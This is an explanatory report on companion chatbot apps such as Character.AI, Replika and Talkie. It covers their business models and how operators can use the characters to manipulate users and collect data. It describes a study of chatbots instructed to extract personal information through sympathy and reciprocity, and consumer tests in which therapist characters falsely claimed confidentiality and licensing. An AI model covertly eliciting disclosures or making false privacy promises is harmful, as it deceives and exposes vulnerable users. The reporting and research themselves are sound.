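# Companion chatbots as tools of corporate manipulation and data collection

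## What companion chatbots are and what their operators control

A companion chatbot is an AI character designed for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance, rather than for single tasks. People talk to it by text or voice, usually in a phone app, and return to the same character over time. Its operator is the company that runs it, sets its instructions and holds its records. When someone confides in a character called Maya, for example, their messages go to the operator's servers, and the operator's software writes Maya's answers.

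People confided in software long before these apps. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a simple program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining companion chatbot*, an article for the advertising trade site PPC Land, that users still told it their troubles, which alarmed Weizenbaum. Mass-market products came much later. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014, Replika followed in 2017, and Character.AI opened to the public in 2022 with characters that users write themselves.

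Two US states now define companion chatbots in law. California's definition, signed in October 2025, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's narrower definition requires the system to retain information between sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both states exempt customer service bots and products marketed for efficiency or technical help. Rijo concludes that a product's function determines whether it is covered, regardless of its label, but the exemption for efficiency tools depends partly on marketing.

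### Dedicated apps and general assistants

The best-known dedicated apps are Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Nomi. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines five companion apps in detail. Replika allows one companion per user and shows it as an animated figure in a room that the user can decorate. Nomi also starts from a single relationship, but subscribers can create more characters and put several in a group chat. Character.AI has a library of over 18 million user-made characters, and Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz also offer catalogues of characters.

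Many people get company from a general assistant instead. OpenAI sells ChatGPT mainly as a tool, but some users grow attached to it. When the company replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, attached users protested so strongly that it restored the old model for those who paid, as Claypool (2026) reports in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a critical study for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Some companies have also added companion characters to larger products, as Meta did with Facebook and Instagram and xAI did with its assistant Grok.

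Character.AI's latest figures are about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day in the app. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave these figures in a sworn declaration when the company entered bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. An earlier chief executive had reported 20 million users and 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Less active users may have left, or the company may have changed how it counts. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s from October 2025, and Adams did not state whether the new averages date from before or after that change.

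Talkie appears to be larger. 中华网's *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a Chinese market report, cites a tracking firm's estimate that Talkie had more than 30 million monthly users outside China in July 2026. The report also lists PolyBuzz among the leading apps.

The analytics firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps earning revenue in mid-2025, 128 of them launched that year. By then, users had downloaded such apps about 220 million times and spent $221 million in them, including $82 million in the first half of 2025. A year later, Rijo put six-month revenue for romantic and adult apps alone at $162.8 million. These totals depend heavily on who counts and what they include. Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of advertising space, lists 4,346 companion apps, more than ten times the Appfigures number. Most of them can't matter much commercially, since the top tenth of apps in the Appfigures data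 took 89% of the revenue.

Surveys show how many people use any kind of chatbot for company. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots. Some 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's chart from that survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Among adults under 30, one in five sought emotional support from them, according to another Pew chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

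Other surveys produce far higher numbers. Rauh and colleagues cite one in which 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion, and an international one in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. Differences in age and country explain part of the gap, and differences in question wording probably explain more. Pew's figures are more reliable for American adults because its panel represents the whole adult population.

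Even 4% of US adults is roughly ten million people, close to Character.AI's worldwide audience. ChatGPT's app alone reached a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). If one in fifty of those users turned to it for company, they would outnumber Character.AI's users. Nobody has established the actual share, but at this scale, rules written only for dedicated companion apps could miss much of the activity.

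### The path of one message

Suppose a user writes to Maya, "Bad day. My sister still won't talk to me." The message goes to the operator's servers, where software combines it with other text before any AI model processes it.

The first piece of added text is the system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that the model reads before the conversation. It describes the character and sets rules for it. For example, it might say that Maya is 27, teases gently and never discusses certain subjects. Users often write part of this description themselves. In the apps that Rauh and colleagues studied, users could set a character's age, background story and even its "thoughts". They normally can't see the operator's part, which the operator can change overnight for every user at once. It could add an instruction to mention the paid plan or to make a sponsored recommendation, meaning one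 that a third party pays the operator for.

A large language model, the kind of AI that produces the replies, retains nothing by itself from one conversation to the next. The operator's software therefore saves notes or passages from earlier chats and inserts those that seem relevant. In this example, it might add that the sister is called Anna and that the quarrel began in March over their mother's care. The operator decides what to save, how long to keep it and when to bring it up. Some apps show users a list of memories, but the operator designs that list, and it may not match everything in storage. Replika presents some of its material as the character's diary, which according to Rauh and colleagues strengthens the illusion that the character goes on living while the app is closed.

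The assembled text then goes to the model, which has learned from vast amounts of writing to predict how a text continues. The model writes the reply a few letters or a word at a time. The operator chooses the model and can train it further. The operator may also have the model generate several candidate replies and pick one using a second model, called a reward model, that scores them.

Some operators adapt existing models, while others build their own. Character.AI cut costs by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to press reports of Adams's declaration relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). MiniMax, which operates Talkie, makes its own models. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the app among its consumer products, alongside its work on language, speech and video models. Users rarely learn which model is answering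 them. If the operator replaces it, they may notice only that their companion's personality has changed, roughly as happened to the people attached to GPT-4o.

Before the reply appears, the operator can filter it, turn it into speech or add features that imitate human conversation. Documents filed in a Texas court in December 2024 list such features at Character.AI, including typing indicators, programmed pauses and an "um" or "uh" in the voice. The user might then see a reply such as "Oh no, Anna again? Is this still about your mum? Tell me everything." This reads as concern, but the user cannot tell whether the question came from the character description, the model's general habits or an instruction to keep conversations going.

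Last, the operator stores the exchange in a log and can hold much more data than the chat history the user sees. Character.AI's records include IP addresses and location information as well as conversations, according to the Turkish news article *İflas eden Character.AI, 21 milyon kullanıcının verilerini 10 milyon dolara satabilir* (Webrazzi, 2026). A company can also use such a log to infer facts the user never stated, such as an illness or a low income. If the business is sold, the log can be sold with it. In Character.AI's pending bankruptcy sale, user information goes to the buyer together with the platform, so that adult users keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

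### Persuasion, manipulation and dark patterns

An operator with this much control over a reply can use it to influence the person reading. Some of that influence is ordinary and fair persuasion, which gives people reasons or information to weigh for themselves. Manipulation bypasses or exploits their judgement. A dark pattern is a design that benefits the company and harms users by distorting their choices or the information they receive.

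A user on a free plan might ask Maya whether the paid plan is worth having. It would be persuasion if Maya answered, "It adds voice calls. You said typing hurts your wrist, so you might like it." This answer favours the company, but the user can check the claim and decide. It would be manipulation if Maya answered, "I get so lonely when I can only read your words. Don't you want to hear me?" This answer uses guilt instead of facts about the plan, and the model runs only when the software calls it, so it does not spend the time between messages waiting. A dark pattern could be the reply, "I recorded something just for you. Tap to listen," when there is no recording and the tap opens a payment page with a full year already selected.

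The categories overlap only partly. A cancellation button buried five menus deep, for example, is a dark pattern that uses no manipulative language. Rauh and colleagues use an established definition under which a design can be a dark pattern regardless of what its maker intended. This helps researchers, who can inspect an app's screens far more easily than its designers' motives.

A friendly tone seems a poor test of manipulation. It matters more whether the operator uses the tone to bypass the user's judgement on a decision, such as whether to buy something or spend another hour online. Claypool calls the design of companion products "inherently deceptive" because they imitate care that nobody feels. The companies reasonably answer that adults know they are talking to software, choose it freely and often enjoy it, much as they enjoy a novel. The evaluation by Rauh and colleagues, though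 critical, leaves some room for that answer. It recorded human-like design separately from dark patterns, and its study of reviews of that design included favourable ones because some users like it.

### How a conversation differs from a web page

Websites have tried to influence their visitors for decades, and companion chatbots can use some of the same methods unchanged. Unlike a web form with fixed fields, a chatbot can also ask about anything, follow up on a vague answer and return to the subject a week later. Its questions invite self-disclosure, or sharing personal information about oneself, and ignoring a friendly question feels ruder than leaving a field blank.

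A chatbot can also adapt to a user far more closely than a website can. Websites personalise mostly by choosing among existing pages, products or advertisements, while a language model writes new sentences for one person, using what that person has just said. If the user calls the paid plan too expensive, the next reply can address the price. If the user mentions feeling alone since the quarrel with Anna, the chatbot can respond to that loneliness in a way that serves the user or the operator.

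Companion chatbots can also appear to care. People tend to respond to apparent openness or sympathy by opening up themselves, which is called reciprocity, and a character can prompt this by sharing a worry or remembering a sister's name. Rijo argues that pauses and "ums" do not improve an answer and only make the output easier to mistake for a person's. This criticism is less convincing for a companion than for a tax calculator, because the feeling of talking with someone is much of what users come for.

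A good salesperson or a close friend can do all of these things too, but a single companion operator directs millions of such conversations at once and keeps a record of each. The operator can also measure engagement, meaning how many messages people send, how many minutes they spend or how many days they return, and adjust the characters to increase it.

### Three grades of evidence

Claims about companion companies rest on evidence of very different strength, but public debate often treats it as equal. The strongest evidence documents what an operator does, through sworn statements, its own policies or recordings of the product in use. Rauh and colleagues gathered this kind of evidence by following a script through each app on freshly reset phones, before and after paying, and checking for notifications after 4 and 25 hours away. In one app, HiWaifu, a full-screen video advertisement played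 every time the user opened a chat. Their method shows what appears on screen, but it cannot reveal a system prompt or the reasons behind a design.

Some documents are also more reliable than others. Adams gave Character.AI's user numbers under oath, whereas Xiaoice's operator claims about 660 million users but has never had the figure audited. Accusations in a lawsuit are unproven until evidence supports them, even when the filing is long and detailed.

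Experiments provide a different grade of evidence. They can show that a chatbot is able to have some effect, helpful or harmful, under test conditions, but not whether any company seeks that effect or whether it lasts. In a Harvard Business School study that Claypool describes, 15-minute sessions with an AI companion over a week relieved loneliness better than watching YouTube videos did. This counts in the companies' favour, although a week is short. Claypool contrasts it with a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT of nearly 1,000 people, in which those who spent more time with a chatbot each day were lonelier and saw less of other people. This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because participants largely chose how long to talk, and loneliness may have led them to talk more.

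The remaining grade, conjecture, covers claims inferred only from motive or technical possibility. Claypool reasons that companies competing for attention have a strong incentive to exploit overuse and to collect as much sensitive information as they can. This is plausible and gives investigators a good reason to look. But an incentive does not show that a company acted on it, and its strength depends on how the company makes its money.

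## How companion companies earn money and what each source of income rewards

Most people who use companion apps pay nothing. Fewer than 5% subscribe, according to Deepsee.io research that Rijo cites. The operator still has to pay for computing every time a free user sends a message. It can cover that cost by persuading more users to pay, showing advertisements, or raising money from investors who expect the business to be worth more later.

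Even so, companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Detailed financial accounts are rare. The best come from Character.AI, which had to give sworn figures to a bankruptcy court, and MiniMax, the operator of Talkie, which had to publish its finances to sell shares in Hong Kong.

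### Subscriptions

Character.AI's paid plan costs $9.99 a month. In March 2026 App Pricing Lab, a site that tracks app prices, found Replika plans in the US App Store at $7.99 and $14.99 a month and at $49.99 and $69.99 a year. Some smaller apps charge by the week, such as *AI Chat Girlfriend*, whose App Store listing offers weekly plans from $6.99 to $14.99 and a yearly plan at $59.99. Someone who paid $9.99 every week would spend about $520 in a year, while the yearly plan costs about as much as six weeks at that price. The operator may expect few weekly subscribers to stay much longer than six weeks, or it may have set the weekly price to make the yearly one look cheap.

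Replika's paid plan lets users set their companion's status to "Romantic Partner", see messages and photos that are otherwise blurred, and make voice calls, according to its help page. Selling intimacy this way gives an operator a reason to let free users grow fond of a character before showing them what they are missing, though this motive is inferred from the offer.

Once someone subscribes, their value to the company depends on how long they stay. Companies estimate this with customer lifetime value, which is the monthly margin divided by monthly churn, the share of subscribers who leave each month. Here is a hypothetical example. Maya's operator keeps $6 a month from each subscriber after paying for computing and app-store commission, and 20% of subscribers cancel every month. Of 100 people who make a first payment, 80 make a second, 64 a third, and so on, which averages out at five payments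 each:

- At 20% churn, $6 ÷ 0.20 = $30 per subscriber.
- At 15% churn, $6 ÷ 0.15 = $40 per subscriber.

Cutting monthly churn from 20% to 15% increases what the operator earns from each subscriber by a third, from $30 to $40, without a price rise or new customers. If churn stayed at 20%, the operator would have to raise its monthly margin from $6 to $8 to earn the same $40. The formula is crude because it assumes that the same share of subscribers leaves every month, whereas many quit early and the rest tend to stay. But it shows why subscription companies watch churn so closely.

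They also spend heavily to attract users. In a draft prospectus for its share listing, MiniMax reported spending $84.9 million on promotion in 2024, nearly three times its revenue that year. That figure covers all its products, and MiniMax has since cut the spending. But a company that spends so much on attracting users needs them to stay long enough for it to recover the money.

The formula does not include people's reasons for staying. Giving the chatbot a better memory or a funnier character lowers churn, and so can making the cancellation page hard to find.

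### In-app currency and paid features

Replika also sells virtual currency, in packs of gems that cost $0.99 to $19.99 in the United States. Users can spend gems in the app's store or convert them into coins. According to Replika's page on coins, users also earn coins as their relationship with the character "levels up", and they get a reward for each day they open the app, with a secret gift on the seventh day, after which the count starts again. These free rewards bring people back to the app, where the company sells gems.

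Income from individual purchases rises with their number, so the operator gains by giving users frequent small reasons to buy. KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom* describes how Talkie has sold a gacha feature, a paid random draw familiar from mobile games. Users pay before they know what they will get, and those who are disappointed may pay again.

So far, in-app purchases have brought in little of the income at companies that publish figures. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, earned about $958,000 from top-ups in the first nine months of 2025, or 5% of their income, according to MiniMax. Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI added in-app purchases in early 2026, but subscriptions and advertising account for nearly all of the revenue the company declared for August. The share could be much larger at apps that promote their currency more aggressively.

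### Advertising

Companion companies earn money from non-paying users through advertising. It brought Talkie and Xingye $11.2 million in the first nine months of 2025, about 60% of the apps' income, compared with $6.6 million from subscriptions. In 2024 the advertising share was 75%. The company's accounts contradict an earlier KrASIA report that Talkie relied mainly on subscriptions and purchases.

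Character.AI started showing advertisements in mid-2025. Its monthly advertising income rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, nearly matching the $2.8 million from subscriptions, according to the chief executive's declaration as described by Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*. If every subscriber paid the full monthly price, $2.8 million would come from about 280,000 people, or about 2% of the app's monthly users. Advertising is therefore the main way to earn money from the other 98%. Advertising partners wire the money to the company's main bank account, according to a court motion that Rijo also describes.

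Advertising income rises with the time users spend in the app. Suppose that a free user of Maya's app sees one advertisement every ten minutes and that advertisers pay $5 per thousand views. This user brings in 45 cents a month at half an hour a day, and $1.80 at two hours a day. A subscriber on a flat fee would pay the same in both cases. These numbers are invented, but the principle matches MiniMax's accounting, which records most advertising income when a user views or clicks on an advertisement.

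In its draft prospectus, MiniMax also said it expected advertising to keep contributing to its income as its "user base and engagement levels expand". A company that earns money from advertising gains from conversations with no natural end, notifications that bring people back, and extra advertising breaks, as long as the interruptions don't drive users away. It may also gain from knowing more about its users, if advertisers will pay more to reach particular kinds of people. Some advertising firms now place ads inside chatbot conversations, where such knowledge could be especially useful.

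There is also a fair case for advertising, because it lets people use a companion for free, including those who could not afford $10 a month. Many users would probably choose ads over a fee.

### Conversations as training material

Companion companies can also use conversations to improve their models. If people abandon a chat after one kind of reply and continue after another, the company learns which kind to train for. It isn't paid per conversation, so it benefits indirectly, through a better product and a higher valuation.

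Character.AI and its investors once promoted the company as a "closed-loop" AI maker, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. In such a loop, conversations improve the model, and the better model attracts more conversations. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023 (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In August 2024 Google paid roughly $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that also brought back the founders, according to Rijo. Both sums reflect more than the value of the conversations, since the investors were also betting on the team and its technology, and Google was also hiring people.

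Conversations are more useful for training when there are many of them and they are varied, and those of people who never pay count too. This gives an operator a reason to keep a free plan, store chats for a long time and write privacy terms that allow broad reuse. This reason is probably weaker for a company that no longer builds its own models. Futurism argues that Character.AI's switch to open-weight models undercut the promise that had made the company valuable. Conversations can still help adapt a model that someone else built, so they may have lost only part of their value.

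### User records when a company is sold

The winning bidder for Character.AI's app offered $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale, which the court has yet to approve, would include the brand, models, server contracts, user accounts and chat data.

The bid does not price the chats separately. If all of it were for the records of the roughly 21 million US accounts, each account's records would be worth about $1.18. The actual value must be lower, because the working app and its brand are also worth something. In the same auction, Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without the app or any chat histories. That was nearly as much cash as the bid for the whole consumer business.

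Even at a low price, a possible sale gives an operator reason to keep records and reserve the right to transfer them, particularly if the company is running out of money. Storing text is cheap, and a buyer may want users to find their characters and shared history intact, so an operator that deletes old conversations has less to offer.

### Why long use does not guarantee profit

Long use does not by itself make a companion company profitable. Character.AI's active users averaged two hours a day, yet in August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on revenue of $5.3 million. It had spent $56.1 million on computing since January, according to PYMNTS, or about $7 million a month, which was more than its monthly revenue.

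Judging by rough averages, an extra hour from a free user probably lost money. Twelve million users at two hours a day make about 720 million hours a month. Computing cost about one cent per hour of use at the time, while advertising brought in about a third of a cent and total income was about three quarters of a cent. The computing bill may include some work other than answering users, and the figures may not all describe the same months.

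Koebler reports that the company partly blamed legal costs but described the business as unsustainable even without them.

MiniMax's consumer products, which include Talkie and a video generator, also had thin margins. They cost more to run than they earned in 2024. In the first nine months of 2025, the company kept less than five cents of each dollar they earned after direct costs. Computing made up more than 90% of the whole company's direct costs in that period.

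Operators may still have an interest in long use, since a company can pursue engagement at a loss while it hopes for investment or cheaper computing. Character.AI has made its computing cheaper. It spent $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, compared with $7 million a month this year. As an hour of conversation gets cheaper to provide, a company needs fewer advertisements to make it profitable and has a stronger incentive to prolong conversations.

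### Whether subscriptions align the company with the user

Subscriptions look like the healthier business model because users, rather than advertisers, pay the company and can cancel if they are dissatisfied. Under a flat fee, heavy users also cost the company more in computing, so it has no direct reason to stretch a chat from one hour to two.

The lifetime-value formula shows where this argument weakens. In the table, again hypothetical, Maya's operator charges everyone the same fee, but its margin on each subscriber depends on how much computing that person uses.

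| Subscriber | Monthly margin | Monthly churn | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats moderately and cancels when bored | $6 | 20% | $30 |
| Chats for hours and feels unable to leave | $3 | 5% | $60 |
| Hardly chats but never gets round to cancelling | $8 | 5% | $160 |

The attached subscriber brings in half the monthly profit of the moderate one but stays four times as long, and so yields twice the total profit. A long stay would increase the operator's loss only if computing cost more than the fee, and the operator could then limit messages or switch heavy users to a cheaper model. The most profitable subscriber is one who keeps paying but has more or less forgotten the app. Payment in advance has a similar effect. MiniMax collects subscription fees upfront and does not refund them, so a user who loses interest early has still paid for the whole term.

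Subscriptions align a company's interests with its users' only as far as users can leave easily and judge well whether the companion is good for them. They weaken the company's incentive to take up users' time but give it a stronger incentive to get users attached. Many operators also combine subscriptions with virtual currency or advertising, so they may have several of these incentives at once, even with paying users.

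The companies' own documents support part of this account. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), MiniMax reports that its consumer revenue doubled to $42.6 million and attributes the growth to "higher user engagement" and a greater willingness to pay. This is direct evidence that a companion operator connects engagement with income. However, the figure does not separate Talkie from the video generator, and people also use a product more when it improves.

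One critic, Rijo, says companion companies measure commercial success by how deep a user's relationship with the chatbot is and how long it lasts. Both this claim and Claypool's warning about overuse are inferences from the business model. The accounts show how much money came in and from whom, but they contain no record of anyone changing a character to make users stay longer or reveal more.

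## How a chatbot draws out personal information

People tell companion chatbots a great deal about themselves without prompting from the operator. The operator can get them to tell more by having the chatbot's character ask questions, show sympathy and make promises. Researchers have measured some of these effects in experiments, and outside testers have recorded similar techniques in commercial apps.

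### Why people confide in machines

Many people find it easier to admit something embarrassing to a machine than to a person, because a machine won't think less of them. Chiu and Foote (2026) heard this from several of the 15 users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps they interviewed in early 2025. One took problems to Replika to avoid burdening friends, and described the character as "just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Others talked to their companions about their health, families or finances. They also felt safe because the chatbot couldn't gossip to anyone they knew.

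People may forget, too, that anyone else could read what they type. By the 1990s researchers had suggested that people get an illusion of privacy because their answers seem to disappear into the computer. Chiu and Foote distinguish horizontal privacy, which concerns what other people find out, from vertical privacy, which concerns what companies and governments find out. Someone who tells Maya about the quarrel with Anna can be fairly sure that Maya won't repeat it to Anna, but the same message gives the operator a record of the quarrel. On a social network, a user can trust a friend while distrusting the platform, but a companion is part of the platform, so whatever a user confides in it also goes to the operator.

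Reciprocity gives people another reason to confide. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) tested whether it works with computers. In one experiment, people interviewed by a computer were more likely to reveal intimate information if the computer first disclosed something about itself. They were also more likely to do so if the questions moved gradually from casual matters to intimate ones. A second experiment suggested that an intimate exchange can change how consumers behave in later interactions, which could help a company sell them something. Moon ran these experiments about two decades before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, so reciprocity does not seem to require a machine that understands the answers.

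In a Korean experiment, Park, Lee and Yoon had a computer character tell participants about itself. When its disclosures were more intimate, participants disclosed more deeply but liked and trusted the character less. They expected to grow closer in the long run to a character that kept to general remarks at a first meeting. An operator that uses intimate disclosures to get personal information quickly could therefore weaken the attachment that keeps subscribers paying.

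A chatbot also draws out more personal information when its questions are relevant to the conversation. If a user has just mentioned the quarrel with Anna, "Were you two close as children?" sounds like interest and brings out family history, while "What year were you born?" sounds like a question on a form.

### A trial of chatbots built to collect information

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how much difference an operator's instructions can make. They set up four versions of a chatbot:

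- The ordinary chatbot had no instruction to collect anything.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information at every turn.
- The benefit-based chatbot first answered the user's request and then asked for personal information.
- The reciprocal chatbot also answered and asked, but it added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences, acceptance of the user's feelings and assurances of confidentiality.

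The researchers ran each version on three freely available language models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and the much larger Llama 3 70B, which made twelve chatbots. They recruited 600 adults through Prolific, a site for paid research studies, and paid them $4 each for about 20 minutes. They excluded 98 people who had failed attention checks, hardly used the chatbot or ticked the same survey answer throughout. That left 502 participants, or 40 to 45 per chatbot.

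Each participant talked to one randomly assigned chatbot about any subject they liked. Participants knew beforehand only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. The researchers explained the full purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

Zhan and colleagues counted disclosures using NuExtract, a language model designed to extract facts from text. They used it to search each conversation for 103 categories of personal information, such as names, jobs and credit card numbers, and a participant's score was the number of items found. One researcher coded 60 of the conversations by hand, and the results largely matched the software's, with an agreement of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. All items count equally towards the score, so a hobby adds as much as an illness, and a false name as much as a real one.

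The direct and benefit-based chatbots collected the most items of personal information, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly fewer than either, but significantly more than the ordinary chatbot, to which most people revealed almost nothing. Participants disclosed their age, hobbies and country most often. They disclosed health conditions and income less often, perhaps because they were more careful with this information or because the chatbots asked for it less.

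Zhan and colleagues had expected the benefit-based chatbot to collect the most personal information, but it did not collect more than the direct one, possibly because the two often behaved alike. In 54% of cases, the direct chatbot answered the user's request before asking for information, although its instructions did not require this.

Participants viewed the reciprocal chatbot much more favorably than the direct and benefit-based ones, which they thought asked for too much, posed a greater risk to their privacy, and asked less relevant and less justified questions. They trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one and were about as unlikely to report giving it false information. Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective, but this refers to its gathering extra information while raising little suspicion, since it did not collect the most items.

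The researchers checked some of the self-reported lies against participants' Prolific profiles or obvious signs in the chat. They confirmed that 40 people had given false details, 16 to a direct chatbot, 17 to a benefit-based one, 4 to a reciprocal one and 3 to an ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot seldom asked for anything people might lie about, so its low number means little. The reciprocal chatbot's low number is more informative, because that chatbot asked for personal information about as often as the direct and benefit-based ones did. However, the researchers did not count true items separately, so their results don't establish which strategy yields the largest amount of accurate information.

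The conversations help explain these opinions. People expressed discomfort with the questions in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the benefit-based one, but in none with the reciprocal one. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one participant wrote about a direct chatbot. Another had asked a benefit-based chatbot for advice about changing jobs and expected questions about skills, but it asked for a name and an age. The reciprocal chatbot's questions stayed closer to what people wanted to discuss.

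A few participants disliked the reciprocal chatbot's stories, which they found "inauthentic", but nobody complained about its supportive manner. This fits the finding by Park and colleagues that people can be put off when a machine confides in them. The trial does not cleanly repeat Moon's experiment, because the chatbot mostly told stories about others and also offered sympathy and promised secrecy, any of which could have made the difference.

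Llama 3 70B collected significantly more items than either of the smaller models. Participants noticed that it asked for a lot of information, sometimes with several questions in one message, but they did not trust it less. Mistral 7B often stopped asking after the first few exchanges and only answered participants' questions. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and operators can now use far more capable ones. These would probably follow instructions to collect personal information more reliably, but it is unclear whether users would tell them more.

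### Conversation compared with a web form

Zhan and colleagues also showed a web form to 50 other people. It offered them a more personal chat in return for details such as age, religion and income, and had an open box for anything else. Only 12 people, or 24%, disclosed anything. Three completed every field, and all three gave false information.

The researchers compared the form with the two chatbots that had collected the most personal information, one benefit-based and one reciprocal, both running on Llama 3 70B. Of the 40 people who talked to the benefit-based chatbot, 39 disclosed personal information, as did 40 of the 43 who talked to the reciprocal one. On average, they answered 84% of the benefit-based chatbot's personal questions and 88% of the reciprocal one's.

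Their answers also contained much more detail. In the form's open box, one person wrote that they liked country music. A participant who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice described how they had met their partner at 16 and how their mother still opposed the relationship.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of conversation. The researchers picked the two most successful of the nine chatbots they had instructed to collect information. The form also described every item as optional and had a button for continuing without it, whereas the chatbots asked their questions in the middle of a conversation. But an operator could exploit this difference, because in a conversation people decide about their privacy through many small answers rather than in one visible decision, as on a form. Conversation alone was not enough, however, since people told the ordinary chatbot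 very little and revealed more to chatbots instructed to ask for information.

The trial provides limited evidence about companion chatbots because participants had only one session with an unfamiliar chatbot and no time to grow attached to it. Some may have answered its questions because they thought they were being paid to, or because they trusted a university study more than they would trust an unknown app. However, many gave the chatbot false answers about details Prolific already held, so they seem to have been protecting themselves much as they would elsewhere.

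Longer use might increase disclosure. Several of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed started with basic facts and shared more as the character came to seem more human. They gave its memory of earlier conversations as one reason, and one found it easy to "overshare, especially by mistake". Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they suggest that 20 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot could understate what people tell a companion over months.

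### Invitations to disclose in commercial apps

Nobody has published a system prompt from a companion operator that resembles those in the trial. But the apps have features that encourage users to disclose personal information, and Rauh and colleagues recorded several in November 2025.

Replika starts with a long survey about new users' desires and mental health. The answers can help tailor the companion, which many users want, but the operator also receives sensitive information before users know whether they like the product or trust the company. Like the trial's web form, the survey offers a more personal experience in return for information. People who have chosen to install a companion app may be more willing to accept that offer than the trial's participants were.

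The character's diary in Replika works more like Moon's computer, which disclosed something before asking a question. According to Rauh and colleagues, some entries seem to prepare users to discuss particular subjects and encourage them to reveal more. In Maya's app, for example, an entry might read, "I keep wondering why it's so hard to forgive family." A user who has quarrelled with a sister would have an obvious reply. The model may tend to write such entries without Replika having intended it.

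Characters in all five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined expressed openness, vulnerability or longing from the first conversations and soon claimed a connection with the user. If the Korean experiment's findings apply here, such early intimacy could draw deeper answers but reduce trust somewhat. It may put off fewer people in companion apps, though, because people use these apps for closeness.

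Linky, one of the five apps, also suggested that users turn off their VPN, a service that hides their location from the apps and sites they use. This gave the operator a chance to learn a location that users had chosen to hide, without asking them for it.

### False promises of confidentiality

A character can also encourage people to confide in it by promising to keep their secrets. The best-documented examples come from the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint that 22 US organisations sent to state and federal authorities. The federation, an association of consumer groups, tested the most popular therapist characters on Character.AI and on Meta's AI Studio, which lets people create chatbots for Instagram.

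When the tester asked about private information, the Character.AI therapist replied, "Anything you share with me is confidential," and made an exception only for legal demands such as a subpoena. Meta's character claimed that the conversation was "completely confidential" and that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected it.

The complaint also reproduces a conversation between a journalist from the news site 404 Media and a therapist character on Meta's service. The journalist asked only whether the character was licensed. It claimed that it was, added that everything they discussed was confidential, and used that promise to invite the journalist to confide: "how does that make you feel about sharing what's on your mind?"

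The companies' policies contradicted these promises. According to the complaint, Character.AI could use conversations to train models, create products and market its services, and Meta could use what it collected for advertising and share it with third parties.

*No license required* (January 2026), a joint report by the Consumer Federation of America and the consumer group U.S. PIRG, describes conversations with five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. All five told the researcher that the conversation was confidential, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo also quotes a reply from the federation's tests, which the federation later sent to the judge in Character.AI's bankruptcy: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

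*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a similar promise, quoted in an October 2026 court filing by the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. A Character.AI chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without the user's permission. The company's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose personal information and to transfer it in a sale. Smalley does not report who had this conversation or with which character.

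The federation called the policy it read in 2025 "crystal clear" about the company's right to use conversations. But the US Trustee, whose filing followed an update in July 2026, called it "ambiguous". On either reading, a user who asked the character got a more reassuring answer than the policy supported.

These tests document what the products did in only a handful of conversations, mostly ones in which the tester asked about privacy. They don't establish how often ordinary users receive such promises or how much more those users reveal as a result. Still, when someone takes the precaution of asking whether a chat is private before confiding, a false answer makes that precaution useless.

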